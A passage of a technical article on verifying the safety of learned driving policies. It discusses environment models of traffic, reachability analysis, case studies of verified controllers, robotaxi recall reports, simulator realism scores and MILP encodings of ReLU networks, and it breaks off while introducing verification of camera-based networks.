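# Verifying the safety of learned driving policies without a formal model of traffic

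## What does it mean to verify a driving policy, and why is a model of traffic usually needed?

Motion planning is the part of automated driving that decides a car's path and speed over the next few seconds, including when it brakes and for whom. Classical planners search through candidate paths or solve an optimisation problem under rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned policy is a trained neural network that maps what the car observes to a planned motion or a control command. The car it drives is called the ego vehicle. As early as the late 1980s, a network called ALVINN turned images of the road into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, laser and radar returns, maps, route commands and sometimes written instructions among the inputs to today's systems. The output may be steering and throttle,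 or a trajectory that a separate controller follows.

Verifying a learned driving policy means showing that a bad event, such as a collision, never happens in a stated set of situations, or happens less often than a stated rate. Whether a planned motion ends in a collision depends on what other road users do next as well as on the network, and nobody has a reliable description of what they will do.

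### How developers train a driving policy

Most training starts with imitation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is a recorded observation, yᵢ is what the expert driver did at that moment, π_θ is the policy with network weights θ, and L measures how far the two differ. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, describes this as the dominant approach.

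The formula does not account for the consequences of the policy's actions. It treats each recorded moment separately, but on the road each action affects what the car sees next. A car that drifts slightly off the centre of its lane sees a view slightly different from the recordings, plans slightly worse, and drifts further. In an example from Yang and colleagues, it ends up outside the drivable area. Many developers therefore add another training stage after imitation, often reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward r(t) at each step for making progress, driving smoothly and avoiding collisions. Training maximises the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗ r(t), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

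A policy trained by reinforcement learning needs other road users to drive among, and in self-play these are copies of the policy itself. According to *SPACeR* (2025), large-scale self-play can produce robust driving, but policies that maximize reward may also behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested policies that had learned on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no human driving data. They got through constructed intersection scenarios without collisions but relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, perhaps because they had trained only with copies of themselves.

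### The loop and its unknown half

Let x(t) be the state of the ego vehicle at time step t (position, speed, heading) and z(t) the state of all the other road users. The policy π receives an observation o(t), which depends on both. Two update rules then describe the loop:

ego vehicle: x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(o(t)))

other road users: z(t+1) = g(z(t), x(t), w(t))

The rule for the ego vehicle is mostly known. It consists of the physics of one car, f, and a network π, which may have a great many weights, though anyone with access to its file can read them. The rule for the other agents, g, is unknown. The term w(t) stands for everything that affects their motion and that the ego vehicle cannot see, such as where a driver wants to go or whether he is looking at the road. The rule g also depends on x(t). *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026)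 points out that each agent's motion may influence the decisions of the others, so a change to the policy also changes the traffic that the policy meets.

An environment model is any mathematical description of g and w. Notation varies. For example, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, add an input d, which represents the control decisions of other vehicles, to the equations of motion. They argue that a worst-case guarantee has to model d conservatively because the ego vehicle cannot control it.

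The physics of the car is not perfectly known either. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) considers a car on a straight road that approaches a stationary obstacle while a bounded disturbance raises or lowers its acceleration. The car can stop in time if its distance to the obstacle is greater than v²/(2(B − d_max)), where v is the speed, B the braking rate and d_max the largest forward acceleration the disturbance can add. At 20 m/s with brakes that deliver 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m without a disturbance and about 57 m with one of up to 0.5 m/s². Engineers can tolerate this uncertainty because they can measure brakes on a test track and bound the error. They cannot do the same for a city's drivers, and the proof avoids that problem by assuming a stationary obstacle.

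### What there is to prove

A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the absence of a certain "bad event" and contrasts it with a liveness property, which requires that a good event eventually happen, such as arrival at the destination. A single run that contains the bad event is enough to show that a driving policy violates a safety property.

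Zhao and colleagues start from the everyday demand "never cause a collision in traffic". They replace "cause" with "be in", because "cause" raises the question of who is liable, and they give "never" a time horizon. The resulting property is checkable and requires the car to be in the set of collision-free states at every moment of the interval. But a car waiting at a red light can be in a collision because the driver behind it failed to brake, so no policy can satisfy the property unless the proof somehow rules such drivers out.

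Properties can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop property concerns only the policy's output for given inputs, for example that the network commands at least 4 m/s² of braking for every input in some set. Such a property does not depend on the rule g. A closed-loop property concerns what happens over time as the policy, vehicle and other road users act on one another. Nearly every property people want from a car, including the absence of collisions, is closed-loop.

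Good open-loop results can be poor evidence about closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems. The open-loop measure was displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. The closed-loop measure was a driving score from simulated routes on which the other agents react. If lower error perfectly predicted a higher score, the rank correlation would be −1. It was −0.36, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with seven systems. The system with the lowest error had the second-worst driving score.

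A newer open-loop measure, which accounts for collisions, road boundaries and progress over a four-second plan, did far better, with a correlation of 0.90, though across only eight systems. The driving score is also not a safety property, because it deducts points for slowness. The system with the best collision figures ranked third on the open-loop measure and fifth on the closed-loop one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. Guan and colleagues give a structural reason for the general disagreement between the two kinds of evaluation, which is that open-loop evaluation scores the policy in situations the expert got into, while closed-loop evaluation scores it in situations that its own driving created.

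The standard tool for closed-loop properties is the reachable set, which is all the states a system can reach within a given time from given starting states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines this set for a loop that contains a network, both at a single instant and over an interval. In the notation above, one takes every starting state, applies both update rules with every w that the model allows, and repeats the step until the time horizon. If none of the resulting sets contains a collision, the property holds. Computing the sets exactly is intractable for most systems of this kind, so *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses outer approximations, which are sets that contain the true ones. If an outer approximation includes no collision states, neither does the true set. However, the check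 may fail for a safe policy.

A test shows what happened in one situation, a single trajectory through the reachable set, whereas verification establishes the property over a whole stated set or distribution of situations. Calculating the reachable set requires some version of g from the first step. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification in general as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment (traffic, for a driving policy) and the property.

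### One policy, two braking rates

Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the lead car brakes to a standstill. The policy driving the rear car, the ego vehicle, reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s². The ego vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before it starts to brake and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m while braking, or 60 m in all. If the lead car brakes at b m/s², it stops in 20²/(2b) metres. In every row below, the ego vehicle is the faster car until it stops, so the gap shrinks the whole time and only its final value matters. The cars stay apart if the initial gap plus the lead car's stopping distance is more than 60 m.

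| Lead car's braking rate | Its stopping distance | Gap the ego vehicle needs | Outcome with a gap of 38 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 26.7 m | stops with 11.3 m to spare |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 35 m | stops with 3 m to spare |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 40 m | collision at 4 m/s |
| stops dead | 0 m | 60 m | collision at about 13 m/s |

Now let the environment model be that the lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². A gap of 38 m is then provably safe, and the proof also covers every gentler or more hesitant way of braking, since each of these leaves the lead car further down the road. Put 10 m/s² into the model and the same gap is unsafe. The policy is the same in both cases, down to the last weight. (The safe-distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal driving rules, rests on the same kind of arithmetic.)

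The policy fails when the lead car brakes harder than about 9.1 m/s², so tests at 4, 6, 8 and 9 m/s² would all pass and miss the failures just above that threshold. The example also assumes that the policy reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². For a neural network, this is an open-loop property that needs its own proof.

A cautious modeller could verify against the bottom row, where the lead car can stop dead. The ego vehicle then has to keep 60 m of clear road in front of it, or three seconds of driving, and other drivers will pull into that space. If the model lets them pull in at any distance, no gap is large enough. Seshia and colleagues wrote that, for rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model would need, and that a model that allows too much is likely to produce so many spurious failures that verification is useless in practice. So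 the modeller has to exclude some behaviour, and the proof doesn't cover that behaviour.

### Three kinds of claim

People use "verified" for quite different kinds of claim. Three matter here, and the two cars can illustrate all of them.

An all-cases claim is true in every case the model allows. An example is "With a gap of 38 m there is no collision, whatever the lead car does at up to 8 m/s²." Fulton and Platzer defended this strictness, arguing that it is not safe to ignore a disturbance that has only a 5% chance of happening, because it might still happen at some point during a long drive. But the claim applies only to cases within the model, so this example does not cover a lead car that brakes at 10 m/s².

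A probabilistic claim, such as a bound from sampled runs, includes two numbers. For example, engineers might record many braking episodes and conclude, with 99% confidence, that at most one new episode in 1,000 would end in a collision. The one in 1,000 is the violation probability ε, the chance that a new case from the same distribution breaks the property. The 99% is the confidence 1 − β, where β, here 1%, allows for the chance that the recorded episodes were unrepresentative. Because ε is a rate per episode, a car that meets ten such episodes a day could crash about once every hundred days and still be within the bound.

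A conditional claim is true as long as a stated assumption holds. For example, the car will not collide provided that the lead car brakes no harder than 9 m/s². Such an environment assumption can be much less detailed than a model. This one leaves open where the lead car is going, how its driver responds to being followed, and how likely hard braking is. With two cars on a straight road, a conditional claim is almost the same as an all-cases claim, because the model there is also a single inequality. At a busy junction the difference is large, since a full model has to describe how every road user behaves, while an assumption may restrict just one or two quantities. Seshia and colleagues proposed searching for assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee the property, ideally as weak as possible, and simple enough for the car to monitor as it drives. A conditional claim gives no information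 about how often its condition holds.

Verifying a driving policy without a model of traffic still requires assumptions about traffic. For any policy that drives among other cars, and any finite set of recordings in which it did well, there is some rule g for how traffic behaves that agrees with every recording and still has an oncoming lorry swerve across the road tomorrow. A proof of a closed-loop property has to exclude g, and it can do so only by assuming something, such as that tomorrow's traffic comes from the same distribution as the recordings or that lorries cannot move sideways faster than a certain rate. Open-loop properties can be proved without any such rule, but they need a stated set of inputs, and whether the policy will meet only those inputs on the road again depends on traffic.

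## How do models of traffic get real traffic wrong?

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, is about the simplest driving task a policy can learn. Proving that it is safe requires a model of only one other car, but even that model can be wrong in ways that matter.

### A highway without queues

Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, trained a cruise controller on recordings of people following other cars on a highway and then tried to prove that it never collides. They used SpaceEx, a tool that computes outer approximations of reachable sets. Their policy was a hybrid automaton rather than a neural network: it switches between a few driving modes, and in each mode an equation sets the acceleration:

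acceleration = C₁ × (v_lead − v_ego) + C₂ × (gap − desired gap)

The desired gap grows with the ego vehicle's speed, and the constants come from the recordings. The automaton had no rule for situations that never came up in the data, so Lin and colleagues added transitions that return it to its initial state. They also dropped the reaction delay in the original equation because SpaceEx cannot track long histories.

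In the environment model, the lead car can move in any way within fixed limits on its speed and acceleration. The learned controller failed the check under this model, both on the highway and in the city. An outer approximation can fail a safe policy, but there is good reason to think this failure is real. Lin and colleagues calculated that a single-mode version of the controller never brakes harder than 1.68 m/s², even in the worst case they considered at 33 m/s (about 120 km/h). The brakes in the model can deliver 4 m/s². The drivers in the recordings had never come close to a collision, so the data contained no emergency braking for the controller to imitate.

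The remedy was a safety state that makes the car brake fully whenever the gap falls below the distance it would cover in a set time, such as two seconds. With this rule, the controller passed and also stayed closer to human driving than the alternatives. Its error against recorded trajectories was 0.10, compared with 0.14 for a conventional controller and 0.24 for a small neural network with the same rule.

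Lin and colleagues also tried the rule on a follower that may accelerate and brake arbitrarily, and the rule passed there too. The proof therefore does not depend on what the controller learned from people. Under this model, the braking rule is safe whatever policy it overrides.

The limits on the lead car make a collision much easier to avoid. On the highway, the lead car never brakes harder than 4 m/s² and never drives slower than 22 m/s (about 80 km/h). The ego vehicle therefore never has to lose more than 33 − 22 = 11 m/s relative to it, which uses up 11²/(2 × 4) ≈ 15 m of the gap. A two-second rule starts the braking at 66 m, which leaves plenty of room.

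If there were a stationary queue on the same highway, the ego vehicle, braking at 4 m/s², would need 33²/(2 × 4) ≈ 136 m to stop. If it were still doing 33 m/s when the rule took over at 66 m, it would hit the last car in the queue at about 24 m/s. Even if it had braked at 1.68 m/s² from the moment its radar picked up the queue, 150 m away, it would hit that car at about 18 m/s. In the city version, the lead car never drops below 3 m/s, so it never stops at a red light.

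Lin and colleagues tested a stricter rule, which at top speed starts braking at the full 136 m. They noted that it covers the full range of speeds but advised against it, because gaps that large cause poor car-following and traffic jams.

### A verified racing car that hit the wall

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, left out other road users. They used a neural network to steer a small racing car through hallways with right-angle turns. The network's only input came from a LiDAR scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays.

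Their model had two parts. The first describes how the car moves:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ

v̇ = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h)

θ̇ = v tan δ / (l_f + l_r)

Here x and y are the car's position, v is its speed, θ is its heading, δ is the steering angle and u is the throttle. l_f and l_r are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear. Ivanov and colleagues estimated the constants c_a, c_m and c_h from the real car. They held the throttle at 16. With c_m = 0.2 and c_h = 4, the speed then levels off at 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s.

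The second part describes what the car observes. Each ray returns the distance to a wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the wall's perpendicular, up to a maximum of 5 m. In this model, every ray that reaches a wall comes back.

The safety property was that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds. A tool called Verisig checked this by cutting the strip into slices 0.5 cm wide, or thinner where the proof failed, and computing reachable sets for each slice.

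Of 12 networks that used 21 rays, seven passed. The average slice took between one and two and a half hours. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 slices for one network and ran for more than 24 hours on the other two. With 61 rays, it produced no proof, and a full scan has 1,081. The neural network took only about a tenth of the computing time. The car and its surroundings took most of the rest, because a ray near a corner may hit any of several walls and the tool has to check each possibility.

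Ivanov and colleagues then ran each of the 12 networks on the real car in a hallway, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. DDPG and TD3 in the table are the reinforcement learning algorithms they used to train the networks.

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, normal hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
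| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A ray that strikes a reflective surface can bounce away and not return, so the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. The model did not include this case. Even with the surfaces covered, some of these faults still occurred and caused verified networks to crash in 6 of 70 runs that should have been safe according to the proof.

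In the covered hallway, verified networks completed 91% of runs and unverified networks completed 90%, so the proof did not separate the safer networks from the others. Ivanov and colleagues concluded from these runs that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. In the normal hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety much better than the proof did, and the two verified DDPG networks did worse than the four unverified ones. The effort needed to verify a network was more informative than whether it had a proof. Both verified DDPG networks had needed thinner slices, which Ivanov and colleagues interpreted as a sign of sensitivity to small changes in the input.

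Once they knew about the fault, they could reproduce it in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. A DDPG network that had crashed in all ten real runs stayed safe in 24% of simulated runs, and a TD3 network that had avoided crashing in nine of ten real runs stayed safe in 83%. But they could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. They also learned which fault to model by watching the car crash, which is acceptable for an indoor car at 2.4 m/s but for few other vehicles.

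### Wrong predictions on public roads

Driverless cars have crashed because their software wrongly predicted what another vehicle would do. US manufacturers have to describe safety defects in recall filings, and some filings describe the faulty prediction in detail.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car in that lane came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

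Waymo (2024) attributed the two crashes to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's motion. The recall covered 444 systems. Waymo described the configuration as exceptionally rare, which may well be true, but the crashes were not independent, because both cars ran software with the same defect and encountered the same truck.

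Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a crash in which the software mispredicted the movement of an ordinary city bus. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, with two sections joined by a hinge, pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a Cruise car. The software detected both sections at first, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise put the impact at about 10 mph and called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". The recall covered 300 systems.

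Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a more recent case. On 8 April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi without passengers collided with a car in Las Vegas. The software defect arises above 40 mph, when another car edges out of a driveway and then stops. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan a path based on that prediction.

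These errors were in onboard prediction, the part of the software that estimates where other road users will go next so that the car can plan around them. None of the filings concerns a verification model or describes a proof that turned out to be wrong.

They are still instructive, because an onboard predictor is also a model of how other road users behave. Cruise's software in effect assumed, correctly, that the back of a bus follows the front, but it guessed wrong about the front section, which it could not see. If engineers had verified the planner against a model containing the same guess, they could have proved that it would keep clear of every bus in the model. The proof would not have applied to the real bus, which did not move as the model assumed.

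The companies also had strong reasons to get these predictions right and plenty of driving to learn from. A separate team writing an environment model for a proof probably wouldn't have thought of a pickup towed backwards at an angle either.

### Learning the model from data

Perhaps people should not write such models by hand at all. Shin, Shin and Bae (2022), in *Environment Imitation*, proposed training the environment model on logs from road tests. If δ_r is the real environment's update rule, the aim is to find a learned rule δ_v that minimises

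|ψ(M_r, φ) − ψ(M_v, φ)|

where φ is the requirement under test, M_r and M_v are the policy running in the real and the learned environment, and ψ measures how well the requirement holds. Their case study was a lane-keeping system on a small robot vehicle, and they report accurate models from less than 30 seconds of driving. With such a model, engineers can run thousands of simulated tests for the price of a few real ones.

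An environment model trained on logs has the same weaknesses as a policy trained on logs. Small errors compound, which Shin and colleagues list among the main difficulties. The logs also cover only the states that one policy reached. Shin and colleagues hoped to reuse the model for new versions of the controller that have never been on the road. But a new version may steer in ways the old one never did, and the logs don't determine what δ_v should return in those cases.

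This may be a small problem for lane-keeping, where the environment consists of tyres and tarmac, which respond to unfamiliar steering angles much as they do to familiar ones. Human drivers are less consistent. Suppose someone had trained a model of the lead car on the recordings that Lin and colleagues used. Those recordings contained no emergencies, so the learned lead car would probably brake gently, and the original cruise controller might well have looked safe behind it. The missing emergencies would have weakened both the policy and its test. Lin and colleagues found the defect only because they set the lead car's limits by hand and allowed it to brake harder than the learned controller could.

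### What a realism score measures

Most recent work on learning traffic from data concerns simulators. The simplest simulator replays recorded traffic around the new policy, but recorded cars do not react. If the ego vehicle brakes where the original car kept going, the recorded car behind drives through it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked for simulated road users that can respond to whatever the ego vehicle does and that match the full distribution of human behaviour.

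Older simulators such as SUMO use hand-written rules for following the car ahead and changing lanes. Many learned simulators work rather like language models. A network predicts the next short piece of motion for each road user from the map and everyone's recent movements, then repeats the process. Researchers also call these networks world models, a term that includes networks for generating future camera images.

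The leading benchmark, known as WOSAC, came out of Montali and colleagues' paper. Each scene is a recording of 9.1 seconds, as *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes. The simulator receives roughly the first second and generates the other eight, 32 times over. The score then compares the 32 versions with what really happened. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write it as

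score = Σ_d w_d [ Π P̂_{d,a}(k*_{d,a,t}) ]^(1/|V|)

Here d is a feature of the motion, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object or distance to the edge of the road. For each road user a, the benchmark sorts the simulated values of the feature into 20 bins. P̂ is the share of simulated values that fall in bin k*, the bin containing the recorded value at time t. For each feature, the formula takes the geometric mean of these shares over the set V of all scored road users and moments, then adds up the means with weights w_d. The final score is the average over all scenes and lies between 0 and 1.

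Ahmadi and colleagues report a best score of 0.7867 and a runner-up score of 0.7861. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO on the 2024 edition, which used different weights. Learned traffic seems to resemble real traffic more closely than traffic generated by hand-written rules does.

It is unclear how close a simulator that scores 0.7867 is to perfect. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because the formula rewards the share of runs that match the one recorded outcome, and some of its runs would show other things the same drivers might have done. Ahmadi and colleagues also used the score as the training reward, which raised their simulator's score from 0.7824 to 0.7867. They acknowledge that scores may be levelling off partly because of flaws in the metric rather than because the simulators are nearly right.

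A bigger problem for safety is that the score is an average. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, occurs in one scene in 10,000 and a simulator never produces it. Even if the simulator scored zero on all those scenes, its overall score would fall by at most 0.0001, a sixth of the gap between the top two entries, so it could still rank first.

The score can also miss timing errors. It pools each road user's values over the whole eight seconds so that a simulated driver isn't penalised for not copying the recording moment by moment. But a simulated car that brakes two seconds late can fill the same acceleration bins as one that brakes on time, even though at 20 m/s it travels another 40 m before braking. Other features, such as the distance to the nearest object, may capture some of the difference.

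The score also does not cover everyone in the scene. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the official rules favour road users with a long enough valid track, and it adds rates of collisions and other abnormal events for all moving road users. Such a rule tends to exclude vehicles that drop out of the sensors' view partway through, as the front of the San Francisco bus did.

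The recordings also show only how people responded to what the recorded car did, not how they would have responded to a different policy. When *ECoSim* (2026) tests its simulator on counterfactual scenes, it has to use the behaviour of other road users in similar situations. It treats these tests separately from those in which the recorded future is available.

WOSAC is still useful for its purpose, which is to measure how human the simulated traffic looks. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) chose it for that reason over another benchmark that relies mostly on safety checks with fixed thresholds. But a high score is not evidence that a policy will crash as often on the road as it does in the simulator.

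### Is a simulator harder to validate than a car?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, argues that showing a simulator is faithful is at least as hard as showing the car is safe. To confirm that a policy crashes as rarely on the road as in the simulator, engineers have to know how often it crashes on the road, which is what the simulator was supposed to estimate. Even if the two rates agree almost perfectly, that validates the simulator only for the policy tested. An updated policy might, on very rare occasions, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the old policy never did this, a simulator that doesn't represent the drivers' confusion could still have passed every comparison.

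The racing car offers a small test of this, although there were no people around to react to it. All 12 networks were tested in the same hallway and against the same model, but the effect of the model's error depended on the policy. If Ivanov and colleagues had validated the model with only the verified TD3 networks, the missing rays would have looked like a minor problem, because these networks completed 45 of 50 runs in the normal hallway, about as many as with the reflective surfaces covered. But a verified DDPG network, with a proof from the same model, crashed in all ten of its runs there.

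The central step of the argument is sound, but the conclusion that validating a simulator is harder than building a safe car doesn't follow in general, because it depends on what the simulator is for. Searching for failures requires much less fidelity than estimating a crash rate. If a simulated car crashes, engineers can judge whether the crash could happen on a real road. A simulator that misses half of all dangers is still useful for finding the other half.

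A claim that failures won't occur depends on the accuracy of the simulation and analysis behind it. Two days after the Las Vegas collision, Zoox concluded from simulation and analysis that the defect would occur only above 40 mph, and it resumed driverless operation in areas where the cars stay below that speed. A real crash had already shown that the defect could occur above 40 mph, but Zoox had only the simulation and analysis to support the claim that it wouldn't occur at lower speeds.

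The argument also has less force against models that set limits on traffic instead of imitating it. The model of the lead car in the cruise-control proof had to allow everything that real lead cars do, but it could also allow much that they never do without making the proof wrong. To validate such a model, engineers need to know whether any drivers go beyond its limits, not how often drivers brake hard or slow down. Recordings can never fully prove that all drivers stay within the limits, but they can quickly show that some don't. One recording of a stationary queue is enough to show that highway traffic does not always move at 22 m/s or more.

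## What can be proved about the network alone?

Engineers need only the network's weights, a set of inputs and a limit on the output to prove an open-loop property. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so they can't test each one. Verification tools instead rewrite the network as a system of inequalities and search for an input that breaks the limit. If no such input exists, the property holds for the whole set.

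### From network to inequalities

The simplest networks to verify consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights, which gives a number z, and outputs h = max(0, z). In other words, it passes z on if z is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The sum is linear, which suits a solver, but the maximum has a kink at zero. To handle the kink, the tool gives each unit a yes-or-no variable b, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, then h = max(0, z) is equivalent to four inequalities, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) shows:

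h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

With b = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. With b = 0, the first and third force h = 0.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic. Starting from the range of each input, the tool works layer by layer, computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's z. The unit is always on if l is at least zero and always off if u is at most zero. In either case, the tool can drop the binary variable b.

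Suppose a network controls the brakes of a car that is catching up with another. Its inputs are the closing speed v in m/s and the gap d in metres, and it has two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, 2v − d)

h₂ = max(0, 2v − d − 6)

braking = h₁ − h₂

The network commands no braking until the gap d is shorter than 2v, the distance the car closes in two seconds at closing speed v. It then brakes harder as 2v − d grows, up to a maximum of 6 m/s². The property to prove is that it commands braking of at least 4 m/s² whenever the closing speed is 10 to 12 m/s and the gap is 10 to 15 m.

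Over these inputs, 2v − d lies between 5 and 14, so the first unit is always on. The sum in the second unit lies between −1 and 8, so that unit can be on or off and needs a variable b. Interval arithmetic alone can't prove the property. It combines the smallest h₁ (5) with the largest h₂ (8) and returns a lower bound of −3 m/s², which would mean the car might accelerate. But these two values never occur together, because both units depend on the same 2v − d.

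Splitting on b solves the problem. If the second unit is on, the braking is (2v − d) − (2v − d − 6) = 6. If it is off, the braking is 2v − d, which is at least 5. The weakest braking is therefore 5 m/s², at a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 15 m, and the property holds.

A network with n undecided units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, too many to try one by one, so solvers use branch and bound. They first let every b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear problem whose minimum can't be higher than the true one. If that minimum satisfies the property, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver fixes one b at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the calculation for each case.

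Tight bounds save a lot of splitting. In the example, the easy problem with l = −1 and u = 8 has a minimum of exactly 5, so the solver needs no splitting. The bounds l = −8 and u = 8 are also valid, but they lower the minimum to 1.5, which is too low to prove anything. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used one constant for both bounds and warned that a large constant weakens the easy problem. With small constants and other shortcuts, their solver ran about a hundred times faster.

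### A highway network in 2017

In an early use of this encoding on a driving network, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues at fortiss, a Bavarian research institute, checked a motion predictor for highway driving (*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2017). The network's 84 inputs described the ego vehicle's speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output was a probability distribution over the ego vehicle's sideways velocity and forward acceleration.

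They wanted to make sure the network never suggests a large leftward velocity when a vehicle is on the left. For each of six networks of different sizes, they used the solver to search for the highest mean leftward velocity over all inputs with a vehicle on the left.

| Network (layers × units per layer) | Highest mean leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 s |
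| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s (3.7 hours) |
| 4 × 60 | no maximum found before the time limit | – |
| 4 × 60, second attempt | proved never to exceed 3 m/s | 11,060 s (3.1 hours) |

A motorway lane is about 3.5 m wide, so a car takes more than seven seconds to cross it at 0.47 m/s and less than two at 2.11 m/s. The networks had learned from the same data, and Cheng and colleagues had checked beforehand that it contained no examples of the dangerous behaviour. Some of the networks still failed the property, so clean training data was not enough to ensure that a network satisfied it, and the developers could not have told which networks would fail by looking at the data.

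The second attempt on the largest network succeeded because the solver only had to prove a limit of 3 m/s, which is easier than finding the exact maximum. It could discard every branch whose upper bound was below 3 m/s, whereas finding the maximum requires splitting branches until the overall upper bound meets the best value found. But the result is weak, since a car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a lane in little more than a second.

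The property also concerns only the mean. If this is the mean of the whole distribution, a network that assigns equal probability to a hard swerve left and an equally hard swerve right would have a mean of zero and satisfy the property.

Testing could hardly have replaced the solver. Some safety standards require tests that exercise every decision in a program, and every ReLU unit is a decision. The smallest of the six networks has 40 of them, which allows up to about a trillion combinations of active and inactive units.

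Verification tools are far faster today. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The best tools still use branch and bound, but they calculate the bounds on graphics processors. One benchmark network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights.

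But the sets of inputs in these problems are often tiny. Some of the properties for the 138-million-weight network allow changes to only one pixel of one image. In another benchmark, the task is to check whether a network still recognises an object after the camera has moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The fortiss property covered every highway situation with a vehicle on the left, and a property that broad is much harder to prove for a network of a given size.

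The proofs also depend on the tools being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so an output very close to the limit can end up on the wrong side. Adding a small safety margin to the property should compensate for rounding, but it won't protect against a bug in the verifier.

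### Which inputs must the proof cover?

The inputs to the fortiss network had plain meanings, so "a vehicle on the left" could be written as limits on a few numbers. For a camera image, nobody can write inequalities over millions of pixels that hold exactly when the road bends to the right. Allowing every possible image doesn't help either, because the solver then finds counterexamples without any texture, which no camera on a road would record.

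Cheng, Huang and colleagues used recorded data to narrow down the inputs in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019). They studied a network from Audi that turns camera images into the next waypoint and heading for the car. They sought to verify that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

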